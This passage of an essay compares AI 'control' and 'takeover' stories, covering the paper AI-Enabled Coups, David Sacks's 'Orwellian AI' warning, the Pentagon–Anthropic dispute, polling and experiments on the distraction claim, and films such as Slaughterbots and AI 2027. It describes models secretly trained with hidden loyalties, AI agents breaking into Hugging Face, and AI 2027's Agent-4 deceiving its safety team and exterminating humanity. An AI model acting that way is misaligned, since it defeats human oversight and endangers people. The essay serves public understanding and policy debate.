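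Other readers defended Chiang by saying that his essay was about capitalism and used AI only as an illustration. This is true of most of the essay, and a company can be dangerous whether or not a superintelligence would be. But he also wrote that sincere fears of AI don't "reflect a real threat" and that nobody needed to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The comparison between companies and AI can't support those statements. If anything, it supports the opposite view, since people created companies, gave them a goal and then struggled to make them pursue anything else. Stross came close to admitting this when he said that the law and similar checks work even worse against "true AIs", which develop too fast for them.

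The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because companies consist of people. An employee can refuse an order, go to the newspapers or resign, and no board of directors would agree to a plan that killed its own members. Companies don't think faster than their staff, and adding more staff helps only with some kinds of work. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, therefore describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense.

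Chiang has a better argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he compared AI to the consultancy McKinsey, which executives can hire to recommend mass redundancies and then blame for them. He imagined an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood them, and argued that it could still do as much harm as McKinsey. He made the point more sharply in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*. He asked whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have an AI that is better than humans at every task and does whatever its owner says. If it instead did what was best for the whole world, whatever its owner said, he couldn't see any corporation buying it.

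The first half of this dilemma is hard to answer, because solving misalignment doesn't improve the makers' own goals. The second half is too pessimistic. Companies already buy AI models that follow most instructions but refuse some, such as requests for help with making weapons, so a product can fall between total obedience and independent benevolence. It matters a great deal who decides what the model will refuse, as the Pentagon and Anthropic found in 2026.

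### Coups without soldiers

Chiang asked Crockett why large corporations behave so much worse than most of the people who work for them. But employees who disapprove of what their employer is doing can sometimes prevent it, and governments depend on their staff too. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

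Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed soldiers to carry weapons, officials to run ministries, and many other people who at least go along with it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the protection this provides. If AI systems can do all these jobs, a leader no longer has to persuade or frighten so many people. They describe three ways a small group could exploit this.

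- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the president and not the law. Each replacement may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to work normally for everyone else. The army then buys it. If later models come from this one, they may inherit the loyalty.
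- **Exclusive access.** The heads of a company or a government project keep the most capable AI for themselves. They can set the equivalent of a huge, highly skilled workforce to planning, hacking or designing weapons before anyone outside knows that it exists.

A conspirator wouldn't have to replace the whole army with machines. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces didn't intervene, so a modest number of robots or drones might be enough if a cyberattack or confusion delayed the human forces.

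*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a danger that control stories usually leave vague, which is that a future ruler with AI would no longer need people who might turn against them. Orwell's Party needs clerks to forge old newspapers and police to watch the clerks, and Winston becomes a danger to it partly because of what he sees at work. An AI could do his job without becoming disloyal. The managers in *Player Piano* also depend on engineers who may turn against them, as Paul does.

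Most of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are meant to restore the checks that human staff used to provide. The paper recommends that AI companies train their models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and let outsiders inspect the models for hidden loyalties. Companies should also protect the models from tampering, including by their own senior staff, and tell the public what their systems can do. Several independent groups should have access to the most powerful systems. Governments should require their AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and should buy it from more than one supplier. The paper also advises against merging the leading AI projects into one, unless other dangers make this necessary.

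These are sensible precautions, but some depend on the people they are meant to restrain. The head of a company can change what its models refuse, and a president who plans a coup won't enforce the rules against it. Other people would have to notice in time. The argument also depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all the important jobs, including physical ones, and on armies allowing it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on how much people in power have needed others' help in the past and how much of that help AI might soon provide.

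### Orwell instead of Cameron

The same fear can support quite different policies. On 3 November 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a podcast with David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks said the real danger of AI was what Orwell described, not what James Cameron showed. According to The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, he found the term "woke AI" too weak and preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI that lies to people and "rewrites history in real time" to suit a political agenda.

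Sacks expected people to get more and more of their information from AI, so whoever shaped its answers could censor what people knew. He also worried about surveillance, because an AI assistant learns a great deal about the person it helps, and a government could use it, much like Orwell's telescreen, to watch and control people.

He mainly blamed Democratic politicians and the officials who would write the rules. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican case as a complaint about state laws against "algorithmic discrimination", which supposedly force companies to build ideas about diversity into their models. The proposed remedy is a single federal standard and open-source models, which anyone can download and change. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) adds an accusation of regulatory capture, meaning that some AI companies ask for rules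 because their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this three weeks earlier.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It named Colorado's 2024 law as one that might make models give false answers. That law mainly covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and it requires companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. A badly written rule of this kind could distort a model's judgement of loan applicants, but that is much more limited than rewriting history.

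The administration had also used its own power to influence what models say. A July 2025 order told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but it requires officials to judge which answers are neutral. Someone who took Sacks's warning seriously would ask how a less trustworthy government might use that power.

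The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, replied to Sacks in 2026 by pointing to private companies. There is good evidence that they can distort answers without a government's help. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi period. Google had adjusted the model to show a range of people but hadn't foreseen this result, and it apologised. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission. If so, one person briefly changed what a chatbot told its users about politics, but the change was clumsy enough to be widely noticed.

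A company could also watch its users more closely than most governments can, because people voluntarily tell chatbots about their health, work and marriages. Sacks's argument therefore applies to companies at least as well as to officials. The podcast's hosts might prefer his version because their firm invests in AI companies. Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026) reissued the conversation in *Replay 2025* as one of their most-discussed of the past year.

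Sacks still had a point that his critics should accept. A company can lose its customers to a rival, whereas a government has police and prisons and can make every company in the country give the same answer. Companies have done plenty of harm, but twentieth-century governments killed people on a scale that no modern company has approached.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A few months after the podcast, the US government and the AI company Anthropic accused each other of wanting too much control. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to insist that AI suppliers permit any lawful use.

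The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private supplier's terms of service adding to the limits that Congress and the courts set on the armed forces. Officials also feared that a company might withdraw its product, or a model might refuse an instruction, during an operation.

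Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 26 February that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed account of a person's life, and do this for the whole population. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that they might one day be necessary for defence, but said present models were not reliable enough to control them.

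The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said allowed lawful uses but ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures. She used the word "Orwellian" for the idea that disagreeing with the government makes a company a potential saboteur. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar designation under another law.

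The surveillance dispute fits only the control picture, since the worry is about software that works well. An unreliable weapon is closer to a takeover story, although a model that attacks the wrong target by mistake isn't seeking power. But autonomous weapons also fit the control picture because, as *AI-Enabled Coups* argues, a drone can't refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone has built it to refuse.

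Each side could also cast the other as the villain. Anthropic's supporters saw a government punishing a company for refusing to help it spy on its citizens, while the Pentagon's supporters saw a kind of technocracy, in which the unelected head of a technology company was telling an elected government how to defend the country. Both complaints have some merit. Anthropic's restrictions might be wise, but they depended on the judgement of its managers, who could change them, and another company was ready to take the contract. Congress could have met both objections by writing the limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier and every president, and voters could hold someone responsible for them.

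### What control stories leave out

Control stories seldom include a machine that its owner can't control. The telescreens in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* never pursue goals of their own, and the robots in *Manna* confine their owners' prisoners without any reported fault. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it had not ordered the attack and gained nothing from it. Investigators who looked for the person who benefited would have reached the wrong conclusion. People who seize power with the help of AI would face the same problem of controlling it as every other developer, and would probably be in more of a hurry.

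There may also be no ruler who intends the harm. Orwell's O'Brien can tell Winston what the Party wants, but nobody intends road deaths. Stross describes something similar in online advertising. Websites earn money by holding people's attention, and threats and outrage hold it well, so their software learns to show people more of both. An engineer who slightly improves that software does not want to make the country angrier. Chiang told NPR that generative AI will have huge effects because companies will adopt it quickly to cut costs. If thousands of employers do so separately, many people could lose their income and influence without anyone having planned it, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Replacing the head of any one company would not help, because the successor would face the same competition.

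A ruler may also depend on machines that he can't check. Dictators have always had to worry about their generals, but they could set one general to watch another, and they had some idea of what generals want. A ruler with an army of AI systems would need other AI systems to tell him whether it was loyal. If a programmer had secretly made both loyal to somebody else, or if both had goals that nobody intended, he would be told that the army was loyal until it stopped obeying him. A successful coup could therefore make a machine takeover easier, because the new ruler would already have given machines the weapons and dismissed the people who might have stopped them.

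Finally, control stories give a poor idea of what central coordination can achieve. Stross mentions two chemicals that governments were right to ban: the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and the lead in petrol, which poisoned people. No factory had much reason to give them up alone. The campaign against smallpox relied on surveillance. Health workers in India went from house to house with pictures of the disease, offered rewards for reporting cases and posted guards outside the homes of the sick. In some places they vaccinated people by force, as the authorities in a control story might. But the campaign eradicated a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century.

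Dangerous AI might need coordination of the same kind. An agreement to limit the most powerful systems would work only if someone could inspect data centres and find out who was breaking it. A reader of Orwell will be suspicious of such an inspector, with some reason, because a power to inspect can grow. That suspicion is most useful when it leads to precise rules about what inspectors may look at and who can dismiss them. The editors of Wells's encyclopaedia needed similar rules, which he never wrote.

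### State or company

The remedy in a control story depends on which villain the author chooses. If the villain is the state, as for Orwell and Sacks, the obvious remedy is to limit what officials can demand, buy or censor. If the villain is a company, as for Eggers and Chiang, the remedy is to enforce privacy laws, break up monopolies and fine people who deceive their customers, which only a state can do.

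Limiting one villain's control over AI can therefore strengthen the other. When a federal government stops states from regulating AI, some officials lose their influence over what models say, but the companies keep theirs. A regulator that can decide how every model must behave could restrain the companies, or it could serve a president who wants favourable answers. Stross's example of capture is a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who went on to run the federal agency that regulates it. When a regulator is captured, it hardly matters whether the state or the company is in charge, because they want the same thing.

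Chiang's own remedy avoids the problem by asking very little of anyone. He ends his 2017 essay hoping that companies will have a moment of insight and reconsider how they practise capitalism. It is hard to see why they would, since he had just argued that the market discourages managers from using such insight.

Open-source AI seems to weaken both villains, since neither a ministry nor a company can easily change a model that people run on their own computers. Such a model would have been some use to Winston Smith, who had no way to check a newspaper against an older copy. But nobody can recall a model once it is public, and anyone can remove its refusals, including a refusal to help with a coup. Owning a copy also matters less if the government or a large company can run a million. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar prefer to divide access to the strongest systems among several institutions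 that can watch one another, such as companies, parts of government and outside auditors. This is slower and less dramatic than a revolt, and it would fail if the institutions cooperated against everyone else.

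## Does attention to one danger reduce attention to the other?

Many people who worry about companies and governments using AI against the public argue that talk of rogue machines draws concern, money and lawmaking away from harms AI already causes. These harms include biased decisions, lost jobs, surveillance and the growing power of a few companies. Experiments have found little sign that such talk makes individuals worry less about these harms. There is much less evidence on budgets and laws, and researchers have hardly looked at power concentration.

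### The distraction claim

The claim that warnings about extinction distract from other AI dangers became prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, saw such warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna asked readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve.

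In interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from pressing issues. One said that such scenarios are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they pose the greatest risk.

An editorial in Nature in June 2023 described how the distraction might work. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians can use the subject to hide their failure to deal with present problems.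 In the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors argued more simply that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

Attention is limited, but we can't tell from that alone what talk of extinction displaces. It might displace news about football, or it might lead people to take an interest in AI and then learn about bias as well. The effect may also differ between people and institutions. Someone can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning discussing extinction can't use that time to discuss surveillance.

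### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about threats to human survival, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

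Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

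The table shows how many points the extinction headlines added to or subtracted from the average rating. A dagger marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by chance.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | not asked | +0.25† |
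| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. In February they also raised the ratings for immediate harm, the opposite of what distraction would do. The only result in the critics' favour came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. That result was probably chance, because it narrowly missed significance after correction (P = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05) and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

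In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, the equal impact ratings are strange, because extinction would also eliminate all jobs. Perhaps people used the scale to express general concern, or found extinction too far-fetched to imagine its effects.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments support this for people who have just read a few headlines. Nobody watched a film, and a few headlines can't reproduce years of exposure to takeover stories. Young and Carpenter's experiment on killer robots couldn't reproduce that exposure either.

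Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could raise one score without lowering another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, and measured whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI and which policies they supported. These questions are closer to what the critics care about, but Hoes and Gilardi don't report the results in the published article. They chart the average ratings of all four groups in June, but report effect sizes only for the extinction headlines and don't discuss whether reading about immediate harms made people less worried about extinction.

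The immediate harms that the article names are mainly bias and other ethical problems, misinformation, and job losses. They don't include power concentration, so these experiments don't show whether takeover stories reduce concern that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else.

### Which messages move people

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling,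 repeating this 15 times with different sets. Respondents therefore couldn't give every danger a high score, as they could in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

If extinction is the least compelling subject for most people, it probably isn't distracting them from the threat to jobs. But this is only indirect evidence against the distraction claim, since a subject that doesn't interest the public can still dominate news coverage or take up ministers' time. The scores are also relative, so a low score doesn't mean that people are indifferent.

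A high score also doesn't mean that people will act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could affect the theme's average. One message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health.

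Trippenbach and colleagues consider extinction a real danger, but they think campaigners should start with concerns about jobs and children. In their view, public anger about a chatbot that harms a child could lead to testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also make a catastrophe less likely. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause. They admit that such a campaign might stop at shallow measures, such as parental controls for chatbots.

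The foundation therefore has an interest in showing that everyday subjects work best, so an independent group should repeat the test. That group would also need to add a theme on power concentration, which the Seismic researchers did not include. Their closest theme, inequality, was among the three weakest.

### News, money and laws

Neither study examined editors, foundations or legislatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms harder to see.

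Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional side of the claim by breaking it into steps. According to the claim, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They found little support for any of these. Investment did rise, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives also influenced debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

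They point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as safety tests.

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think this focus is natural and compare it to climate summits, which don't spend much time on habitat loss. This view is a little generous to the organisers, because bias and surveillance also cross borders when the same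 few companies sell their systems everywhere.

Funding is easier to measure than attention. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on present harms were still receiving money. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's research institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

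Funding for these critics' organisations did not fall. But extinction risk had been prominent for only a few months, and foundations often take that long to decide on a grant. Nobody knows how much foundations would have given without the attention to extinction.

Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. In a simple statistical model, higher interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League but less in AI and copyright. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero, and the model can't rule out that something else affected both kinds of search.

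Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing offensive material from training data, for example, may reduce bias without reducing the risk of extinction. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so people on this side of the argument also have an interest in the answer. The researchers' evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before rogue AI agents and calls for a slowdown were major news.

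### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

At least one well-known supporter of the claim has given it up. In 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about distraction, both among campaigners and in individual people's opinions. He thought that people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

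Attention to one danger may not reduce attention to the other, because people who learn of a new way a technology can go wrong seldom conclude that its other faults are harmless. Many remedies also help with more than one problem. For example, an outside auditor who can inspect a model for bias may also be able to inspect it for dangerous abilities.

Opinion polls fit this idea. In 2025, YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI, but fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs across the country rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

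Worries about extinction and about present harms have mostly grown together, which makes a strong trade-off between them unlikely. This doesn't prove that one worry increases the other. Better AI and more news about it could be raising both, and that could hide a small distraction effect.

### Polls that mention both dangers

When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least a quarter of respondents must therefore have been concerned about human survival while worrying more about people using AI than about autonomous agents.

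CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others.

Rogue AI was getting a lot of attention at the time. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 69% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If such news easily displaced worry about what people do with AI, these polls should show signs of it. The evidence would be stronger if Quinnipiac had asked the same question before the summer.

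But "used by humans to do harm" could mean a fraudster or a terrorist as well as a dictator. Other polls come closer to the control story in some ways, but none of them sets power in a few hands against an AI that escapes control:

- In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general. 76% of Americans were concerned about its effect on government surveillance, and 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.
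- Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies, had people rate 16 concerns about AI. Authoritarian control was among the top three, with misinformation and scams. "Concentration of power caused by AI" was a separate item, as Clearer Thinking lists them, and did not reach the top three.
- In a 2026 poll by CBS News, large majorities thought that AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to give themselves more power.
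- In 2019, 58% of American voters were more concerned about the government and 35% about technology companies. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, the balance has since shifted by 28 points and technology companies are now ahead.

The Clearer Thinking result suggests that wording matters a great deal. The item on authoritarian control gave the example of monitoring and punishing people for their behaviour, which is easier to picture than "concentration of power". People may fear concentrated power without responding to that phrase. In focus groups described by the Foundation for American Innovation, for example, young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to companies and employers.

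The wording of an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026 also makes the two fears hard to separate. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Someone afraid of Skynet would presumably agree with the statement about human control. Big Brother's telescreens are already under human control, but someone afraid of Big Brother might agree with it too.

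One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. For him, at least, the film had not pushed out the worry about work.

### The missing tests

Hungarian researchers argue that present and future AI dangers don't logically exclude each other, and that the question is how to divide attention, research money and regulators' capacity between them (Qubit, *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, 2026, "We have ready-made stories about AI catastrophe, but we find it hard to imagine the positive future"). The only proper experiment on this question tested individual attention, using headlines, and did not include power concentration.

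A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film about machine takeover, a film about people using machines to control others, or an unrelated film. Weeks later, researchers would ask them about machines escaping control and about a few people gaining lasting power, and have them divide a fixed budget between addressing the two dangers. To study institutions, researchers could count hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after an event such as the Hugging Face attack, and compare countries where it received more coverage with those where it received less.

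Even those studies could miss the conflict between the remedies for the two dangers, because a voter equally worried about both might still support putting all advanced AI in one guarded government laboratory.

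## Can fiction show both dangers, and what do AI stories still omit?

Most famous AI stories show either a machine that escapes or a ruler who uses machines, so they don't show such a voter how guarding against the escape could help the ruler. In 2018 Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about the technology in science fiction, tried to find out what else AI films leave out. Writers and campaigners have also made stories to inform people about AI, and one of these, *AI 2027*, contains both dangers.

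### What films leave out

For *Untold AI* (2018), a series on his blog Sci-fi Interfaces, Noessel combined examples from a workshop at a retreat in Norway with lists from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. This gave him 120 films and television series, from *Metropolis* (1927) to releases of 2017. He reported that American companies had made or helped to make 103 of them, and he acknowledged a probable bias towards works in English.

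He asked what each story would lead an audience to believe about real AI, and collected 35 lessons. Then he went through nine manifestos and books by AI experts, listed on Sci-fi Interfaces, and wrote down what the experts want people to do. These texts include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017. He then matched the lessons with the experts' demands and looked at which ones had no match.

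In his first count on Sci-fi Interfaces, 22 of the experts' demands had a counterpart on screen and 27 had none. Films do deal with whether people can switch an AI off and whether its goals match theirs. The missing demands are mostly about institutions and methods:

- An AI should give understandable reasons for its decisions and show how confident it is.
- People should be able to object to a decision and have a human review it.
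- The law should settle who is liable when an AI causes harm.
- Governments should manage the loss of jobs and make sure that everyone benefits.
- Researchers should measure what AI systems can do, so that they notice a dangerous trend in time.
- The public, and legislators in particular, should learn more about AI.

Noessel did find the need to prevent one group from monopolising AI represented on screen. In his ranking on Sci-fi Interfaces, the most common lesson was that AI will be a useful servant. The second was that evil people will use AI for evil ends, just ahead of the lesson that AI will try to subjugate us. Control by people is therefore a common subject in films, but they seldom show the courts, regulators or inspectors who might prevent it.

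Noessel's main explanation is that building something safely is slow and repetitive, which makes it hard to film. An AI that works well also gives a writer little to write about. The lack of stories about monitoring AI puzzled him at first, because writers could easily adapt the formulas of police series and courtroom dramas. He then suggested that such a story would have to explain both the AI and the system that monitors it, which could slow the plot.

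He also found 12 lessons that no expert shared. One is that a machine may suddenly become conscious by accident, as a home computer does in *Electric Dreams* (1984) after someone spills champagne on it. On Sci-fi Interfaces, he explains that the lesson he liked least is that an AI will learn to value life just by getting to know us. This comforting idea suggests that nobody has to work on the machine's goals beforehand.

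He found a correlation of zero between two lessons in films, that whoever controls the drones has the power and that AI will try to subjugate us. He took this to mean that the two lessons never appear together, but a correlation of zero means that they are unrelated, not that they never coincide. *Person of Interest*, which is in his sample, comes close to combining them, since a man deliberately switches on the AI that then rules.

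Noessel himself says that the matching depends on one person's judgement. When he added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped to write, the number of missing demands rose to 29, according to Sci-fi Interfaces. He also ranked the titles by multiplying how well they fit the experts' concerns by their critics' ratings. *Alien* (1979) came first, *Colossus* second and *The Terminator* seventh. In *Alien*, a ship's computer obeys a company that considers the crew expendable.

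Researchers who study AI and its future named different omissions in 25 interviews in the summer of 2020, the same interviews in which some worried that superintelligence distracts the public. Over half wanted more stories about AI helping people make art and music. Others mentioned medicine, teaching, farming, the climate and how biased software harms people who already have little power. Several wanted stories about the useful work that AI does, seen by few people, in factories, warehouses and post offices, though one interviewee admitted that many of these would be "boring stories".

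The interviews show what experts think is missing from AI stories, but nobody counted stories to check. Some of the experts wanted fewer stories about superintelligence because they considered it unrealistic, but they gave their reasons two years before ChatGPT was released. They also thought technology companies and a narrow group of mostly white, male writers had too much influence over what people imagine, and that complaint is less dated.

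### Small weapons, unknown attackers

In November 2017 Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva where campaigners were pressing for a ban on killer robots. In the film, a company boss shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive. He promises that a large order can kill half a city, "the bad half". Unknown attackers then use such drones to murder senators and thousands of students who had shared a political video.

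The drones work perfectly, and people choose the targets. The danger comes from the number of drones, whereas in *The Terminator* one machine pursues one woman. No drone needs an operator, so a few people can launch as many as they can afford. Russell calls such drones scalable weapons of mass destruction. The attackers also choose victims based on their online posts, which combines the surveillance of a control story with the killing machines of a takeover story. Nobody knows who sent the drones, so there is no identifiable ruler like Big Brother to overthrow.

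Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected that the plot depends on doubtful assumptions. It requires governments to mass-produce the drones for use against crowds, terrorists to obtain them in large numbers, and nobody to find a defence, though simple nets can stop a small drone. Russell and his colleagues answered that they wanted a treaty to prevent mass production.

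The war in Ukraine has since given each side of the debate some support. Both armies have used cheap explosive drones in enormous numbers, and Ukraine has hung nets over roads to stop them. But human pilots have flown most of these drones, and a road is much easier to protect than the people of a city.

### Two endings for *AI 2027*

*Slaughterbots* lasts about eight minutes and leaves out how anyone got the weapons. *AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, tells its story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Forecasters had tried this kind of writing before. AI Impacts, a research group, has a project for concrete, plausible histories of future AI, and in 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario covering the years to 2026 for a workshop on such stories.

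In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and China is soon only a few months behind. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a model that does research far better and faster than the company's staff. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and that it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. After someone leaks this to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using the model, knowing that China will continue its own work in the meantime.

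In the first ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's goals and impresses everyone with its advice. The government fears China, so it gives Agent-5 more and more authority, including over weapons and robot factories. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace treaty that suits them rather than humans. In 2030 the factories need the land that people live on, so the AI spreads a hidden disease and then triggers it, killing almost everyone within hours.

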